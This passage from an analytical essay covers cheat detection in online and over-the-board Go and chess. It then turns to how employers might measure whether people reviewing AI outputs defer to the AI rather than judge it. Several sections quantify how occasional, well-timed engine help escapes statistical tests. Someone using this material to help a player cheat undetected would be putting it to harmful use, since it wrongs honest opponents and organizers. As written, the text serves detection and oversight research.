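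At the Corona Cup, an online tournament in 2020, Törmänen and a fellow organizer asked one suspect to play a game during a video call while sharing their screen. The test indicated that the suspect's official rank was wrong, which made honest play more plausible. The organizers convicted nobody, and Törmänen conceded that they couldn't have kept putting this much work into each case for long.

### A camera, an earphone and a hidden phone

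The best-known Go convictions rest on physical evidence. In January 2020, a player at a South Korean professional qualifying tournament filmed the board with a small hidden camera. An accomplice in a nearby internet café entered the position into Leela Zero and sent back the next five or six moves through a wireless earphone. A court sentenced the player to a year in prison, suspended for two years, and 120 hours of community service (Lee, *Eastern District Court Sentences Baduk Player to 1 Year Imprisonment*). It considered the planning, the damage to the tournament and the disposal of key evidence.

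In December 2024, referees at a Chinese championship caught the 2-dan professional Qin Siyue with a phone during a routine check. The Chinese Weiqi Association reviewed video footage and took testimony, concluded that she had hidden the phone in the venue that morning and used an AI program on it, and banned her for eight years (announcement in Global Times' *Chinese Go player Qin Siyue banned for 8 years for AI cheating*, 2025). Chinese media also reported that 73% of her moves matched an AI's, according to Sixth Tone's *China Bans Teenage Go Player for Using AI to Cheat* (2025). That is also the amateur average in Simons's table, though the engine and counting method may well have been different. Without a baseline, the percentage adds almost no evidence beyond the phone itself.

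An accusation is hard to settle when no device is found. After Li Xuanhao beat Shin in the semifinal of the Chunlan Cup, an international tournament, one of Li's teammates accused him of getting help from an AI. The Chinese association investigated for weeks and found no evidence, as Friedel (2023) recounts in *Cheating problem in Go*.

### What Go organizations use now

Go associations have mostly followed the 2018 appeals commission's advice and turned to cameras. The European Go Federation's *Fair-Play Guide for online Go tournaments* (2025) requires players in the federation's main online team events to hold a recorded video call that shows their faces throughout. It bans headphones and doesn't let players leave the desk on their turn. But a camera on the face doesn't show the screen, and Törmänen pointed out in 2020 that a player who controls their eye movements can still read an engine's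 output there.

If someone formally challenges a game, a committee with an odd number of members compares the level of play with the player's "nominal strength" and decides by majority. The guide sets no threshold and names no statistical method. A majority is a lower bar than the unanimous vote that Chess.com requires for titled players. Comparing play with nominal strength also works badly for players with outdated ranks, such as the suspect at the Corona Cup.

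The American city league, which also runs on Pandanet, has stricter camera rules. For 2026–27, Pandanet's *Webcam Rules and FAQ* requires a front and a side camera in the top division, and players must have photos of their setup approved before their first match. To report suspected AI use, a player must supply a recording.

The tournament director then follows the American Go Association's *AGA FairPlay Online Go Tournament Rules and Procedures*. The director can consider results from approved AI analysis tools (after training in how to interpret them), a professional player's assessment, the webcam footage and the players' statements. Anything beyond a warning requires "clear and convincing" evidence, and both players can appeal. The association doesn't publish the reasons for a sanction, partly because it accepts that its procedures will sometimes lead to a wrong decision.

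Neither federation gives an error rate, and no Go server appears to have published a measured one. In the 2020 debate, a senior administrator of the KGS Go Server who posts as Adin argued in reply to Törmänen that organizers should accept being wrong in 1–5% of cases, because honest players were leaving online Go over unpunished cheating. That range was a guess. At 5%, one in 20 players found to have cheated would be innocent. Adin thought this tolerable because he had mild penalties in mind, such as voiding a result or removing an account's rank.

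Another user, gennan, wanted organizers to test any detector about as thoroughly as a medical treatment before relying on it. His test cases included honest players who train heavily with AI, honest players who deliberately imitate it, and cheaters who try to fool the detector.

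## Occasional help and the limits of detection

Selective assistance means engine help on only a few moves of a game. Researchers have begun to measure how much a player gains from it and how often a test can detect it.

### What one or two moves are worth

In *How Much Can a Few Engine Moves Help?*, Keren (2026) measured the gain in games between engines. Stockfish played both sides at 1500 Elo, except that a copy at the program's highest Elo setting, 3190, chose a limited number of White's moves. Each score below is an average over a million games.

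| Help for White | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 0.515 |
| Five moves at random points | 0.585 |
| One well-timed move | 0.705 |
| Two well-timed moves | 0.822 |

White scores slightly more than half without help because White moves first. By the usual Elo formula, help on one well-timed move is worth about 140 rating points, and help on two is worth about 255. Help on five randomly chosen moves is worth only about 50, and help on a single random move gained nothing. At most points in a game, the weaker engine either finds a decent move by itself or loses little by missing the best one.

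These players were engines, and people don't exploit an advantage as reliably. Keren looked at games in which White had reached an expected score of 0.75 by move 30. The 1500-rated engines went on to average 0.81, while people with similar ratings on Lichess averaged 0.64. Across all positions compared, the gap was about 0.08. Subtracting that from the engines' score with one well-timed move gives roughly 0.63 for a human, a gain of about 80 rating points.

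That figure may still be too high. The gap between engines and people was widest for the largest advantages, which very strong moves are most likely to create. The result also applies to only one playing strength. A grandmaster makes fewer serious mistakes for an engine to correct but is better at winning from a small advantage, and nobody has measured how these effects balance.

### How little those moves change a z-score

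Regan's method can be used to estimate roughly how detectable occasional help is. Suppose a player rated about 1500 makes 200 relevant moves in a nine-game tournament. The player always finds the 40 obvious moves and, on average, matches the engine on a quarter of the other 160. The expected total is then 80 matches, with a standard deviation of about 5.5.

If an engine supplies one of the less obvious moves in each game, the player gains 0.75 matches per game on average, or 6.75 over the tournament. The average z-score is then about 1.2, or 1.1 after Regan's correction for dependence between moves. About one honest player in seven scores that high. With two engine moves a game, the average is about 2.2, less than half of FIDE's over-the-board threshold of 5.00.

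At this rate, the average z-score would reach 5.00 after roughly 50 games with two engine moves each, or nearly 200 games with one. The calculation assumes that the reference engine always agrees with the cheat's engine, which makes cheating look easier to detect. But it counts only matches, and a well-timed engine move also avoids a serious mistake, so the z-score for scaled loss might rise faster.

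### Which positions a player got right

A total can also hide a pattern that would look very odd to anyone who checked each position. Suppose honest players of some rating match the engine 80% of the time in five easy positions and 20% of the time in five hard ones, so the expected number of matches is five. One player matches in four easy positions and one hard one. Another matches in one easy position and four hard ones. Both have five matches and a z-score of 0, but an honest player would do as badly as the second player on the easy positions and as well on the hard ones only about once in 22,000 attempts.

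Turk and Polson prove that this weakness affects every statistic that depends only on the positions and the totals, including average centipawn loss. Their remedy comes from rough-path theory, a branch of mathematics that describes how several changing quantities move together. They score how difficult each position is and how good the player's move was, then plot each turn as a point, with difficulty on the horizontal axis and quality on the vertical one. Joining the points in order produces a path, and the area it encloses, called the Lévy area, is positive if the path runs counterclockwise and negative if it runs clockwise. If c_t is the difficulty on turn t and q_t is the quality of the move, the area is:

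A = ½ × sum of (c_(t−1) × q_t − c_t × q_(t−1))

In a three-turn example, the positions are ordinary, hard and ordinary, with difficulties of 0, 1 and 0. An ordinary move scores 0, an excellent one 1 and a mistake −1.

| What the player does | Move quality | Signed area |
|---|---|---|
| Excellent move just after the hard position | 0, 0, 1 | +0.5 |
| Excellent move just before the hard position | 1, 0, 0 | −0.5 |
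| Excellent move in the hard position | 0, 1, 0 | 0 |
| Mistake in the hard position | 0, −1, 0 | 0 |

The first three players have the same total quality, but their areas differ. Turk and Polson assume an honest player's moves get worse as positions get harder, which gives an area of about zero on average. They assume a cheat's moves improve one turn after the position becomes hard, which gives a positive area.

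The assumption about cheats is questionable, because someone who consults an engine in a hard position will normally play its move in that position, not on the next turn. As the third row shows, this produces no area, and neither does an honest player's mistake in the same position. The measure could therefore miss the kind of cheat it is meant to catch, unless the help carries over to the following move.

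Computing separate z-scores for easy and hard positions would be a simpler way to use the same information. In the ten-position example, the second player would get about −3.4 on the easy positions and +3.4 on the hard ones. The analyst would have to fix the dividing line in advance, because trying several would bring back the look-elsewhere effect.

Turk and Polson tested their method on simulated games. They created cheats that totals can't reveal by taking honest games and rearranging the quality of the moves to fit the difficulty of the positions. The average loss stayed at 4.27 centipawns, the match rate at 47.2% and the z-score at −1.05, so the z-score couldn't distinguish the two versions. The new method flagged 61% of these cheats within 40 games, which is a real improvement but falls well short of the clean detection that Turk and Polson claim in their abstract.

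A real cheat would also have to play worse in easy positions to keep the totals unchanged, and most have no reason to. When a simulated cheat took a little help on every move, the totals always ranked the game as more suspicious than an honest one, whereas the order-based score did so only 59% of the time. Turk and Polson recommend combining the two.

### Multiplying evidence from game to game

An organizer who recomputes a player's z-score after every game and acts as soon as it passes a fixed cut-off faces the look-elsewhere effect. An honest player who kept playing indefinitely would eventually pass any cut-off.

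Turk and Polson avoid this by turning each game into a multiplier. They calculate the game's p-value, the share of honest games that would look at least as unusual, and convert it with a formula that keeps the average multiplier for honest games at or below 1. An ordinary game with a p-value of 0.5 gets a multiplier of 0.64, which reduces the evidence, while a surprising game with a p-value of 0.01 gets 4.45, which increases it. The test starts at 1, multiplies by each game's result in turn, and flags the player if the product ever reaches 100.

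In one simulated match with a heavy cheat, nearly all the evidence came from two of the ten games. The product was 2.55 after three games. The fourth game had a p-value of about 0.001, which multiplied the product by 17.75, to 45. The next five games were less unusual and reduced it to 9.7, and then a second very unusual game raised it to 173, past the threshold.

The product behaves like the fortune of a gambler who starts with $1 and bets against the player's honesty. If the player is honest, the bets are fair or slightly unfavorable, so the gambler will have no more than $1 on average, whatever rule they use for stopping. The chance of ever reaching $100 can't be more than 1 in 100, because a gambler who stopped there would then average more than $1. The chance of ever flagging an honest player is therefore at most 1%, no matter when the organizer looks or stops. This is Ville's inequality.

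The guarantee applies to one player. If an organizer monitors 10,000 honest players separately, up to 100 of them may reach the threshold, so Turk and Polson overstate the method when they write that it needs no correction as the number of players grows. They do suggest averaging the products of everyone in a field, which gives a valid test of whether the whole field is honest. But in a field of 500, if the other products stayed small, one player's product would have to reach almost 50,000 to lift the average to 100.

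The guarantee also requires correct p-values. The simulation used 800 honest games as the reference. A real player might have that many games online, but some will be years old. Turk and Polson warn that improvement, new openings or a different time control can make honest games look unusual.

They also simulated cheats who used engine help on a fixed number of moves in each 40-move game. The table shows the share of these cheats that the order-based test flagged within 40 games.

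| Moves with help, out of 40 | Cheats flagged within 40 games |
|---|---|
| 5 or fewer | Almost none |
| 8 | 15% |
| 12 | 79% |
| 20 | 100% |

These figures come entirely from simulated data. Turk and Polson programmed the simulated cheats to improve one turn after a hard position, which is the pattern their test is designed to detect. Real cheats who behave differently could be much harder to catch. The test also allowed a false-alarm rate of up to 1%, which is far too high to convict someone on statistics alone. A stricter threshold would catch fewer cheats over the same 40 games.

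In another respect the table is too pessimistic, though Turk and Polson present it as showing the limits of any method based on move quality. A cheat who adds engine moves to otherwise normal play also raises the total number of moves that match the engine's. If a player normally matches the engine half the time, five engine moves a game add 2.5 matches on average. Over 40 games, that is 100 extra matches against a standard deviation of 20, or a z-score of 5 before any correction. Simple counting could therefore catch some cheats whom the order-based test misses, provided the player's rating is accurate. One or two engine moves a game would still be very hard to detect.

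### A tournament with assigned cheats

Simulations leave out how people behave when they cheat or suspect that someone else is cheating. David Smerdon, one of the experts who examined Nakamura's streaks, studied both in a tournament where he knew who had help. *The intricacies of detecting chess cheaters*, by his collaborator Jordan von Hippel, describes the design. Eight players rated 1700 to 2300 played each other twice online without knowing who their opponents were, with 20 minutes each plus 20 seconds a move.

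Before each round, the researchers told some players that they would be cheats. During the game, they sent those players Stockfish's suggestions at moments they considered critical, and the players could ignore the advice. After the tournament, players could file complaints against their opponents. They gained a point for a correct complaint and lost a point for a false one. A cheat lost 1.5 points if the opponent complained. Prize money depended on the final total.

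PedroPinhata reports in *People Overestimate Their Ability To Catch Cheaters, Chess Grandmaster And Researcher Reveals* that 69% of the accusations were correct. Smerdon compares this with 50% for guessing. A complaint was worth filing only if it was more likely to be right than wrong, so the 69% probably covers the cases where players felt most confident. It doesn't show how many cheats went undetected, and nearly a third of the accusations were against honest players.

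Accusations would be wrong much more often where cheating is rarer. If half the performances involved cheating, as Smerdon's 50% benchmark implies, the accusers' judgment raised the odds that an accused player had cheated from even to about 2.2 to 1. If only 1 in 50 performances involved cheating and the accusers judged equally well, the odds would be about 22 to 1 that an accused player was honest.

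The best predictor of an accusation was how many blunders the accuser had made. Neither the number of engine moves the opponent had played nor the rating gap made players more suspicious. Smerdon suspects that people blame a possible cheat to avoid blaming themselves.

Players who thought they had faced a cheat also performed worse, both in that game and for the rest of the tournament. Most described feeling powerless, as if losing were inevitable. Part of the link within a game may exist because playing badly makes players suspicious. The later games are better evidence that suspicion harms play, although someone who plays badly throughout a tournament may also be quicker to suspect others. With eight players, it is hard to separate these explanations.

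Chessable, the chess-course company that supported the research, reported that the cheats performed better in the games in which they cheated. But the improvement came from the engine moves, and the moves they chose themselves got worse. Smerdon attributes this to distraction and some guilt. The moves that Keren's engines chose themselves did not get worse in this way, which is another reason to expect a smaller gain for people. Smerdon accepts that cheats may get better with practice.

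He and von Hippel then asked other people to judge the games. They selected 72 of the 112 individual performances, balanced between cheating and honest play, and showed each participant seven of them. Participants saw the moves, the time spent on each, a graph of the engine's evaluation and the players' approximate ratings. They could also analyze the games with an engine.

Among more than 4,000 people with verified ratings, the average success rate was about 54%. It was 58% for players with over ten years of experience, and Fabiano Caruana, one of the world's best players, got three out of seven. With a sample this large, 54% is clearly better than chance, but it is almost useless for deciding whether a particular person cheated.

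When von Hippel reported on the survey, 45 of its more than 10,000 participants had a perfect score. Coin flips would produce about 78 perfect scores among 10,000 people, or 53 among the 6,769 players whom Chessable later counted. The top leaderboard scores are therefore weak evidence that some people have a special talent for this.

Participants had a harder task than a fair-play panel does, because they saw unrelated single games with no history of the player. A panel that asks a grandmaster whether moves look human can provide many more games. Still, being confident that one can recognize engine moves seems a poor reason to accuse someone after one game.

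### Players who didn't know that cheating was possible

Smerdon's players knew that some opponents would cheat. *La percepción de ajedrecistas expertos sobre las trampas en ajedrez online* (Sánchez García and Laíz Ibáñez, 2025) studied suspicion among 24 Spanish players who had no such warning. All were men rated from 2100 to 2500, recruited through one researcher's friends and contacts, and the sample wasn't intended to be representative.

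The researchers randomly assigned players to play unaided, to use an engine freely, or to consult one up to three times a game. Each of the 12 unaided players played two online games against an opponent who had engine help, with ten minutes per player plus five seconds a move. Players didn't know their opponent's identity or exact rating, or whether their opponent had access to an engine. The researchers interviewed the players immediately afterwards and revealed the deception in a group discussion at the end of the session.

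Only one of the 12 unaided players reported suspecting the opponent. The players trusted the researchers to give everybody the same conditions, and without the opponent's exact rating they couldn't tell whether he was playing above it. Some also attributed the result to their own bad form. One thought his opponent had stumbled on good moves. Another said that constant defending makes people feel they are playing badly.

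In Smerdon's tournament, bad play made accusations more likely, while here it kept people from suspecting anything. The players' expectations probably explain the difference. Someone who already has cheating in mind can blame a loss on it, while someone who doesn't will look for another explanation. The Spanish study fits this account, since engine users suspected their unaided opponents more often than those opponents suspected them. One engine user began to imagine strange things after an opponent thought for a long time and then played a terrible move.

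In the group discussions, participants also said that strong results in real tournaments arouse more suspicion when the player is a child or comes from certain countries. One observed that a player rated 2700 can play a perfect game without anyone doubting it. They disagreed about a young player rated about 1800 who had come second in a much stronger field. One participant was almost certain that she had cheated because, by his count, 80% of her moves at one event were the engine's third choice. Another thought she had probably spent a year training intensively. The 80% figure is weak evidence because the accuser could equally have counted first or second choices.

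In their preliminary report, *Cheating in Online Chess (Part 1)*, Sánchez García and Laiz Ibáñez also concluded that suspecting the opponent of cheating was enough to harm a player's performance. This agrees with Smerdon's finding, but it comes from interviews rather than a measured drop in move quality.

In *Cheating in Online Chess (Part II)*, Laiz Ibáñez and Sánchez García reported that the players with unlimited help won every game except one, which they drew. Those with three consultations felt the help gave them no sizable advantage. They found single engine moves confusing without the follow-up moves, and some played moves they would never have chosen themselves. One misheard a suggestion and played it even though he said it worried him.

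This seems to conflict with Keren's large gain from a single move. But Keren's engines couldn't get confused or nervous, and their help was well timed. The Spanish players were new to cheating and gave their impressions after two games. They all expected to use the help much better after 200 or 300.

### What follows from a clean record

Turk and Polson caution that passing their test doesn't show that a player is innocent. This is right for light help. If a test catches almost none of the people who take one engine move a game, passing it barely changes the odds that a player cheated this way. Passing is much better evidence against heavy help, because someone who copied most of their moves over many games would almost certainly have failed.

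Suppose 1 in 50 online players cheats, half of them heavily and half occasionally, and a test catches 99% of the heavy cheats and 5% of the occasional ones. Among 10,000 players, there are 100 cheats of each kind. The test misses one heavy cheat and 95 occasional ones, leaving them among roughly 9,900 players with clean records. A player with a clean record has about a 1% chance of being a cheat, compared with 2% before the test, and nearly all the remaining cheats take only occasional help.

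More games should make light cheating easier to detect, but they also give the player's rating time to rise. In the example of a 1500-rated player, one engine move a game adds about 3.4 percentage points to the match rate. If the cheating also raises the player's rating by 80 to 140 points, Regan's model will predict 1.3 to 2.2 of those percentage points from the higher rating. This removes roughly half the excess, so the average z-score after 200 games is closer to 2.5 than to 5. Someone who has cheated steadily for years may therefore be harder to detect than someone who started recently.

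Catching a player who gets only occasional help requires an estimate of the player's strength from games in which help was unavailable, such as closely supervised tournaments. Even that estimate would not settle an accusation about a single move, because a strong player could have found the move unaided.

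## Why agreement with an AI does not show deference

A careful reviewer will approve most of an accurate AI's outputs, so a high approval rate does not show that the reviewer defers to the AI. This limits the most obvious way to apply move matching to reviewers, which is to count how often they approve the AI's outputs. Simple algebra shows how hard it can be to tell a careful reviewer from one who defers by this count.

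### A model of approvals and catches

Suppose an AI gets a share e of its outputs wrong. On each output, the reviewer defers, and so approves it, with probability d. Otherwise the reviewer judges it, and rejects it with probability h if it is wrong and probability f if it is good. Someone who judged everything would reject a share eh + (1 − e)f of all outputs. Deferring shrinks that share in proportion, so:

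approval rate = 1 − (1 − d)[eh + (1 − e)f]

catch rate = (1 − d)h

The catch rate is the share of wrong outputs that the reviewer rejects or corrects. The table applies the model to two imaginary reviewers who each review 10,000 outputs. All the numbers are illustrative.

| | Ana | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Defers on (d) | 80% of outputs | None |
| AI's error rate (e) | 3% | 0.5% |
| Spots an error when judging (h) | 80% | 80% |
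| Rejects a good output when judging (f) | 1% | 0.3% |
| Total rejections | 67 | 70 |
| **Approval rate** | **99.3%** | **99.3%** |
| Errors caught | 48 of 300 | 40 of 50 |
| **Catch rate** | **16%** | **80%** |

Ana and Ben approve the AI's outputs at the same rate, but Ana judges only one in five while Ben judges them all. Ana lets through 252 errors, compared with Ben's 10.

Turning the approval rate into a z-score doesn't solve the problem. With Ana's AI, an attentive reviewer would approve about 966 outputs in 1,000, with a standard deviation of 5.7. Ana approves 993, so her z-score is 4.7, close to the 5.00 that FIDE requires over the board. But if her employer has misjudged the AI and the correct values of e and f are those in Ben's column, an attentive reviewer would also approve 993, and Ana's z-score would be zero. Regan can calibrate his expected match rates on games between honest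 players, but to calculate an expected approval rate, Ana's employer needs to know how often the AI is wrong, which is one of the things the review was supposed to find out.

An approval rate becomes informative once somebody has independently measured the AI's error rate. If the AI is wrong 3% of the time and Ana rejects only 0.7% of its outputs, she can't have caught more than about a quarter of the errors, even if every rejection was correct. Her review is therefore failing, though these rates don't show why.

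With a weaker AI, the same approval rate is compatible with a much wider range of final accuracy. *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022) gives the example of an AI that is right 66.7% of the time and people who follow it 66.7% of the time. Their final accuracy is 100% if they override exactly the wrong answers, and 33.3% if they override only right ones.

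An auditor can't detect deference by checking only Ana's rejections, even though there are few of them to check. About 71% of her rejections are correct (48 of 67). The figure would still be 71% if she judged every output, because deferring removes correct and incorrect rejections in the same proportion. The auditor also has to check a sample of the outputs she approved.

A high rejection rate isn't reassuring either. If an AI errs 3% of the time, a reviewer who rejected 3% of its outputs at random would have a plausible record but catch only about 3% of its errors. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) recommends checking how often and why reviewers reject or correct outputs, and combining these figures with qualitative case reviews, because a high correction rate doesn't necessarily mean good oversight.

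### Deference or too little skill

Measuring the catch rate directly, for example with planted errors, avoids the need to know the AI's error rate, but it doesn't show why a reviewer misses errors. Ana catches 16% of errors because she checks a fifth of the outputs and spots 80% of the errors in those. Carl, a third imaginary reviewer, judges every output carefully but recognizes only 16% of the errors, so his catch rate is the same. Ana probably needs more time or a better reason to look, while Carl needs training or different work, and it would be wrong to accuse him of rubber-stamping.

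To distinguish them, the employer needs an unaided baseline, meaning how well each of them does the same task without seeing the AI's answer. If that baseline is a fair estimate of h, the model gives:

d = 1 − catch rate / h

For Ana, this is 1 − 0.16/0.8 = 0.8. For Carl, it is 1 − 0.16/0.16 = 0.

Real reviewers can look a lot like Carl. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people with at least basic Python skills small programming tasks to complete with an AI coding agent. In some tasks, the agent's code contained a defect that the built-in checks didn't detect. For example, one program was supposed to subtract refunds from a customer's balance but ignored them. Participants knew that the checks covered only basic functionality.

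Participants made 71 attempts at tasks with a hidden defect. They did some checking of their own in 65 of the 71, but fixed the defect in only 28 of the 71 (39%). In 23 attempts, they made only generic checks, such as rerunning the example supplied with the task or asking the agent to check its own code. In another five, they tested for plausible problems that weren't there. Sometimes they produced output that exposed the defect but didn't realize what it meant.

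These people relied on the built-in checks alone in only 6 of the 71 attempts (8%), but an employer who assumed that competent programmers spot 80% of such defects would calculate that they deferred about half the time. Asking the agent to check its own code and accepting the reply is arguably deference too, and counting all the generic checks that way raises the 8% to 41%. Even with a complete record of what people did, the measured rate of deference depends heavily on what counts as a person's own judgment.

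More skilled programmers fixed more of the hidden defects. Self-described beginners fixed 17%, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced ones 57%, though there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Participants usually didn't realize when they had missed the defect. In 34 of the 43 such attempts, they rated their confidence in the solution at 4 or 5 out of 5.

Chen, Luo and Sra (2025), in *Engaging with AI*, collected the baseline as part of their experiment. They asked 108 people 20 questions each about meal planning for diabetes, first without help and then with an AI's answer on display. The AI was wrong in 486 cases, and people's final answers were wrong in 358 of them. Chen and colleagues present this as over-reliance, and there certainly was some, since people abandoned 94 of the 203 correct answers they had started with. But in 264 of the 358 cases, the person had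 already been wrong before seeing the advice. (Some of those people may have swapped their own wrong answer for the AI's, because the published table records only right and wrong.)

Their data also show that the estimated deference rate depends on the baseline. Without help, participants answered 65% of all the questions correctly, but only 42% of those that the AI got wrong, so questions that were hard for the AI were evidently hard for people too. After seeing wrong advice, participants were right 26% of the time. The formula gives a deference rate of 59% with the 65% baseline and 37% with the 42% baseline. The lower figure is fairer, so an employer has to measure the baseline on the kind of item the AI gets wrong.

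Even a well-chosen baseline only approximates h, because checking an answer is a different task from producing one. Someone who couldn't write a program may still notice that it prints a negative age. In that case the unaided baseline is too low, and the formula overstates how attentive the reviewer is.

The model also assumes that reviewers defer at random, but sensible people don't. In interviews before Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment, regular AI users said they checked less when the stakes were low. Suppose Ana judges only the fifth of outputs that look doubtful, and these contain 80% of the errors. Her catch rate is then 0.8 × 0.8 = 64%, and the formula gives d = 20%, even though she approves 80% of outputs unread. In this case d estimates the share of errors she lets through by deferring, which for most purposes is more useful than the share of outputs she defers on.

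### The measures researchers use

Researchers who study reliance on AI have found the same ambiguity. Tejeda, Kumar and colleagues (2022) point out in *AI-Assisted Decision-making* that when people see the AI's answer alongside the question, they may agree because they took the advice or because they had reached the same answer independently. Most of the common measures of reliance try to separate these two cases, and each requires more information than measuring agreement does.

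| Measure | What it counts | What the analyst must know |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement | Final answers that equal the AI's | Both answers |
| Switch fraction | How often people adopt the AI's answer after first giving a different one | Also the person's first answer |
| Weight of advice | How far a numerical estimate moves toward the AI's | Also the person's first estimate |
| Acceptance of wrong advice | Wrong AI answers that people adopt | Which AI answers are wrong |
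| Relative AI reliance | Wrong first answers that people correct after right advice | First answers and right answers |
| Relative self-reliance | Right first answers that people keep despite wrong advice | First answers and right answers |

Weight of advice is the change in a person's estimate after seeing the AI's, divided by the gap between their first estimate and the AI's. If a claims handler estimates a repair at $4,000, the AI estimates $6,000 and the handler settles on $5,500, the weight is 1,500 / 2,000 = 0.75. The measure is undefined if the handler's first estimate was already $6,000.

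A switch or a high weight shows that the advice influenced the person, but not that taking it was a mistake. The AI may have been right, so the analyst has to know the correct answers to judge that. In Chen and colleagues' experiment, people who started with a wrong answer and then saw right advice corrected themselves in 200 of 481 cases, a relative AI reliance of 42%. People who started with a right answer and then saw wrong advice kept their answer in 109 of 203 cases, a relative self-reliance of 54%. Participants therefore both rejected good advice and accepted bad advice, and a single agreement rate would not have separated the two errors.

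Acceptance of wrong advice is the closest research equivalent of a low catch rate, and it has the same weakness. According to Raees and Papangelis, the traditional definition of over-reliance includes cases in which the person's own first answer was already wrong. Relative measures are more precise because they use the first answer to exclude those cases. In 20 of the 22 studies in Raees and Papangelis's review, people gave this first answer before they saw the advice.

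Few workplaces do this, and introducing it might change the behavior the employer wants to measure. *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching* compared showing advice alongside the task with other ways of presenting it. The alternatives showed some potential to reduce over-reliance, but they made people less likely to use correct advice, and overall performance stayed about the same.

An appropriate amount of reliance can also hide poor judgment. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) defines reliance as the probability of following the AI when its answer differs from the person's own. Suppose an AI and a reviewer disagree on 100 yes-or-no cases, and the AI is right in 60 of them. A reviewer who follows the AI in 60 cases has the ideal rate. But if they choose those 60 at random, they can expect to get only 52 cases right (36 by following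 the AI and 16 by trusting themselves), fewer than the 60 they would get by always following it. Guo and colleagues call this discrimination loss, the loss in performance from failing to tell which of the AI's answers to accept.

In a reanalysis of an earlier experiment with law-school admission questions, people followed the AI slightly too often, but this hurt their performance far less than following it on the wrong questions did. This is a strong argument against setting a target rejection rate for people who review AI outputs, because they can meet the target by rejecting the wrong ones.

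Tejeda and colleagues found a way to estimate reliance without asking for a first answer every time, and their method is the closest to Regan's. They had 60 people sort noisy pictures into 16 categories, alternating between blocks with and without an AI's suggestions. From the unaided blocks, they estimated an ability for each person and a difficulty for each picture. In simplified form, the logarithm of the odds that a person gets a picture right is:

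ln(odds) = ability − difficulty

If a person's ability is 1.0 and a picture's difficulty is 0.6, the difference is 0.4, which gives a 60% chance of a correct answer. If the AI is right and the person switches to its answer with probability r whenever the two disagree, the person will be correct with probability 0.6 + 0.4r. If they are correct 80% of the time on such pictures, r is 0.5. Tejeda and colleagues compared estimates made this way with a second experiment, in which 75 people gave their own answer first, and found similar patterns of reliance.

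Unlike most reviews, their task allowed many different wrong answers. With 16 categories, an unaided person with a 60% chance of being right would pick the same wrong category as the AI less than 3% of the time. With r at 0.5, they would do so 51% of the time. Sharing an unusual mistake is much better evidence of reliance than sharing a correct answer. But a reviewer who can only approve or reject has no unusual mistakes to share, because anyone who misses the error approves it, whether they looked or not.

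### What chess has and review often lacks

Regan's method works because chess provides four things that an employer can't take for granted.

| Chess | Most review work |
|---|---|
| An engine far stronger than any player | No judge clearly better than the AI under review |
| A rating for every tournament player | No record of how well the reviewer does alone |
| Millions of games, nearly all of them honest | No large collection of decisions known to involve real judgment |
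| Legal moves with values on a single scale | Outputs that vary in length, subject and risk |

The reference, the standard for judging which answers are right, is the hardest part to replace. A second AI model could grade the outputs, but it may make the same mistakes as the one under review. In some fields the right answer can be found independently. For example, a biopsy can check the reading of a scan, and an original invoice shows what an amount should have been. But an organization that can check every answer cheaply and reliably doesn't need the reviewer. The promising tasks are therefore those where checking every item would be too slow or expensive, but checking a sample is practical.

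Ratings for individual reviewers look feasible where people make many similar decisions, and Tejeda and colleagues' experiment shows how to calculate them. The ratings would have to allow for difficulty, as Regan's model does, because a reviewer who happened to get harder cases would otherwise look careless. Dissanayake and colleagues' participants, for example, fixed the hidden defect 75% of the time in one task and 8% in another. Tejeda and colleagues' participants, however, were online workers sorting pictures with known answers, and rating a claims department would be very different.

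A reviewer's catch rate is hard to estimate because only the AI's errors count towards it, whereas nearly every non-trivial chess move counts towards a player's z-score. A reviewer who handles 1,000 outputs a month from an AI with a 3% error rate will encounter about 30 errors. If they catch five, their true catch rate could plausibly be anywhere from 7% to 34%. If the AI's error rate falls to 0.5%, they will encounter about five errors a month and need six months to reach 30. Pooling reviewers gives an employer more data, but a team's average catch rate of 48% could mean that everyone catches about half the errors, or that half the team resembles Ben and the other half Ana.

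Decisions are much easier to compare when the reviewer chooses from a fixed list than when they involve free text. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, observe that a language model's output can be partly right, and a person may accept its general direction while doubting a particular claim. They suggest measuring how much of the text people change. But a reviewer who rewrites every sentence for style and leaves a false figure in place would score as highly engaged.

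Some tasks have no single right answer. In *Guidance Source Matters*, Narechania, Endert and Sinha (2025) asked people to pick the relevant columns of an unfamiliar dataset for a business report. Nobody could say what number of columns was correct, so the researchers had to devise new measures of how people used the advice they were given.

The tasks that probably come closest to meeting the four conditions are reading screening scans, extracting figures from documents and assigning standard codes to medical bills. They involve large volumes and fixed categories, and experts can establish the right answer for a sample. Code review partly meets the conditions. Tests can expose many defects, but code changes vary greatly in difficulty. An employer can count the edits to a policy memo or career advice, but has no agreed set of errors from which to calculate a catch rate.

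## What review time and interaction logs can show

Interaction logs can show part of how a reviewer reached each decision, which approval rates leave out. For example, they can record when the reviewer opened an output and when they approved it.

### A minimum time for reading

At 300 words a minute, a 600-word output takes two minutes to read. Reading it in five seconds would require a speed of 7,200 words a minute, so someone who approves it that quickly didn't read it. A longer review time doesn't show that the reviewer was careful. A reviewer who took three minutes may have checked every claim, read the text without questioning it, or answered a message while it was on the screen.

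Even a minimum review time can flag a careful reviewer. If 400 of the 600 words are a template that the reviewer knows by heart, 40 seconds is enough to read the other 200. The reviewer may also have read the output earlier, so the employer has to count all the time it was on display. An employer who wants few false alarms can halve the minimum and still flag the five-second approval.

Very short items need a minimum review time measured in seconds. *Habit and Automaticity in Medical Alert Override*, a study of the alerts that patient-record software shows to doctors, treats a dismissal within one second as automatic, because a doctor is unlikely to have assessed the alert's content that quickly. It repeats the analysis with cut-offs of two and three seconds, which is sensible because there is no exact boundary between reading and not reading.

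An employer can also apply the minimum reading time to a whole workload, without logging anyone's activity. A reviewer who has to check 400 outputs of 600 words each in an eight-hour day has 72 seconds per output, so they can't be reading them all.

### Reported reviews lasting seconds

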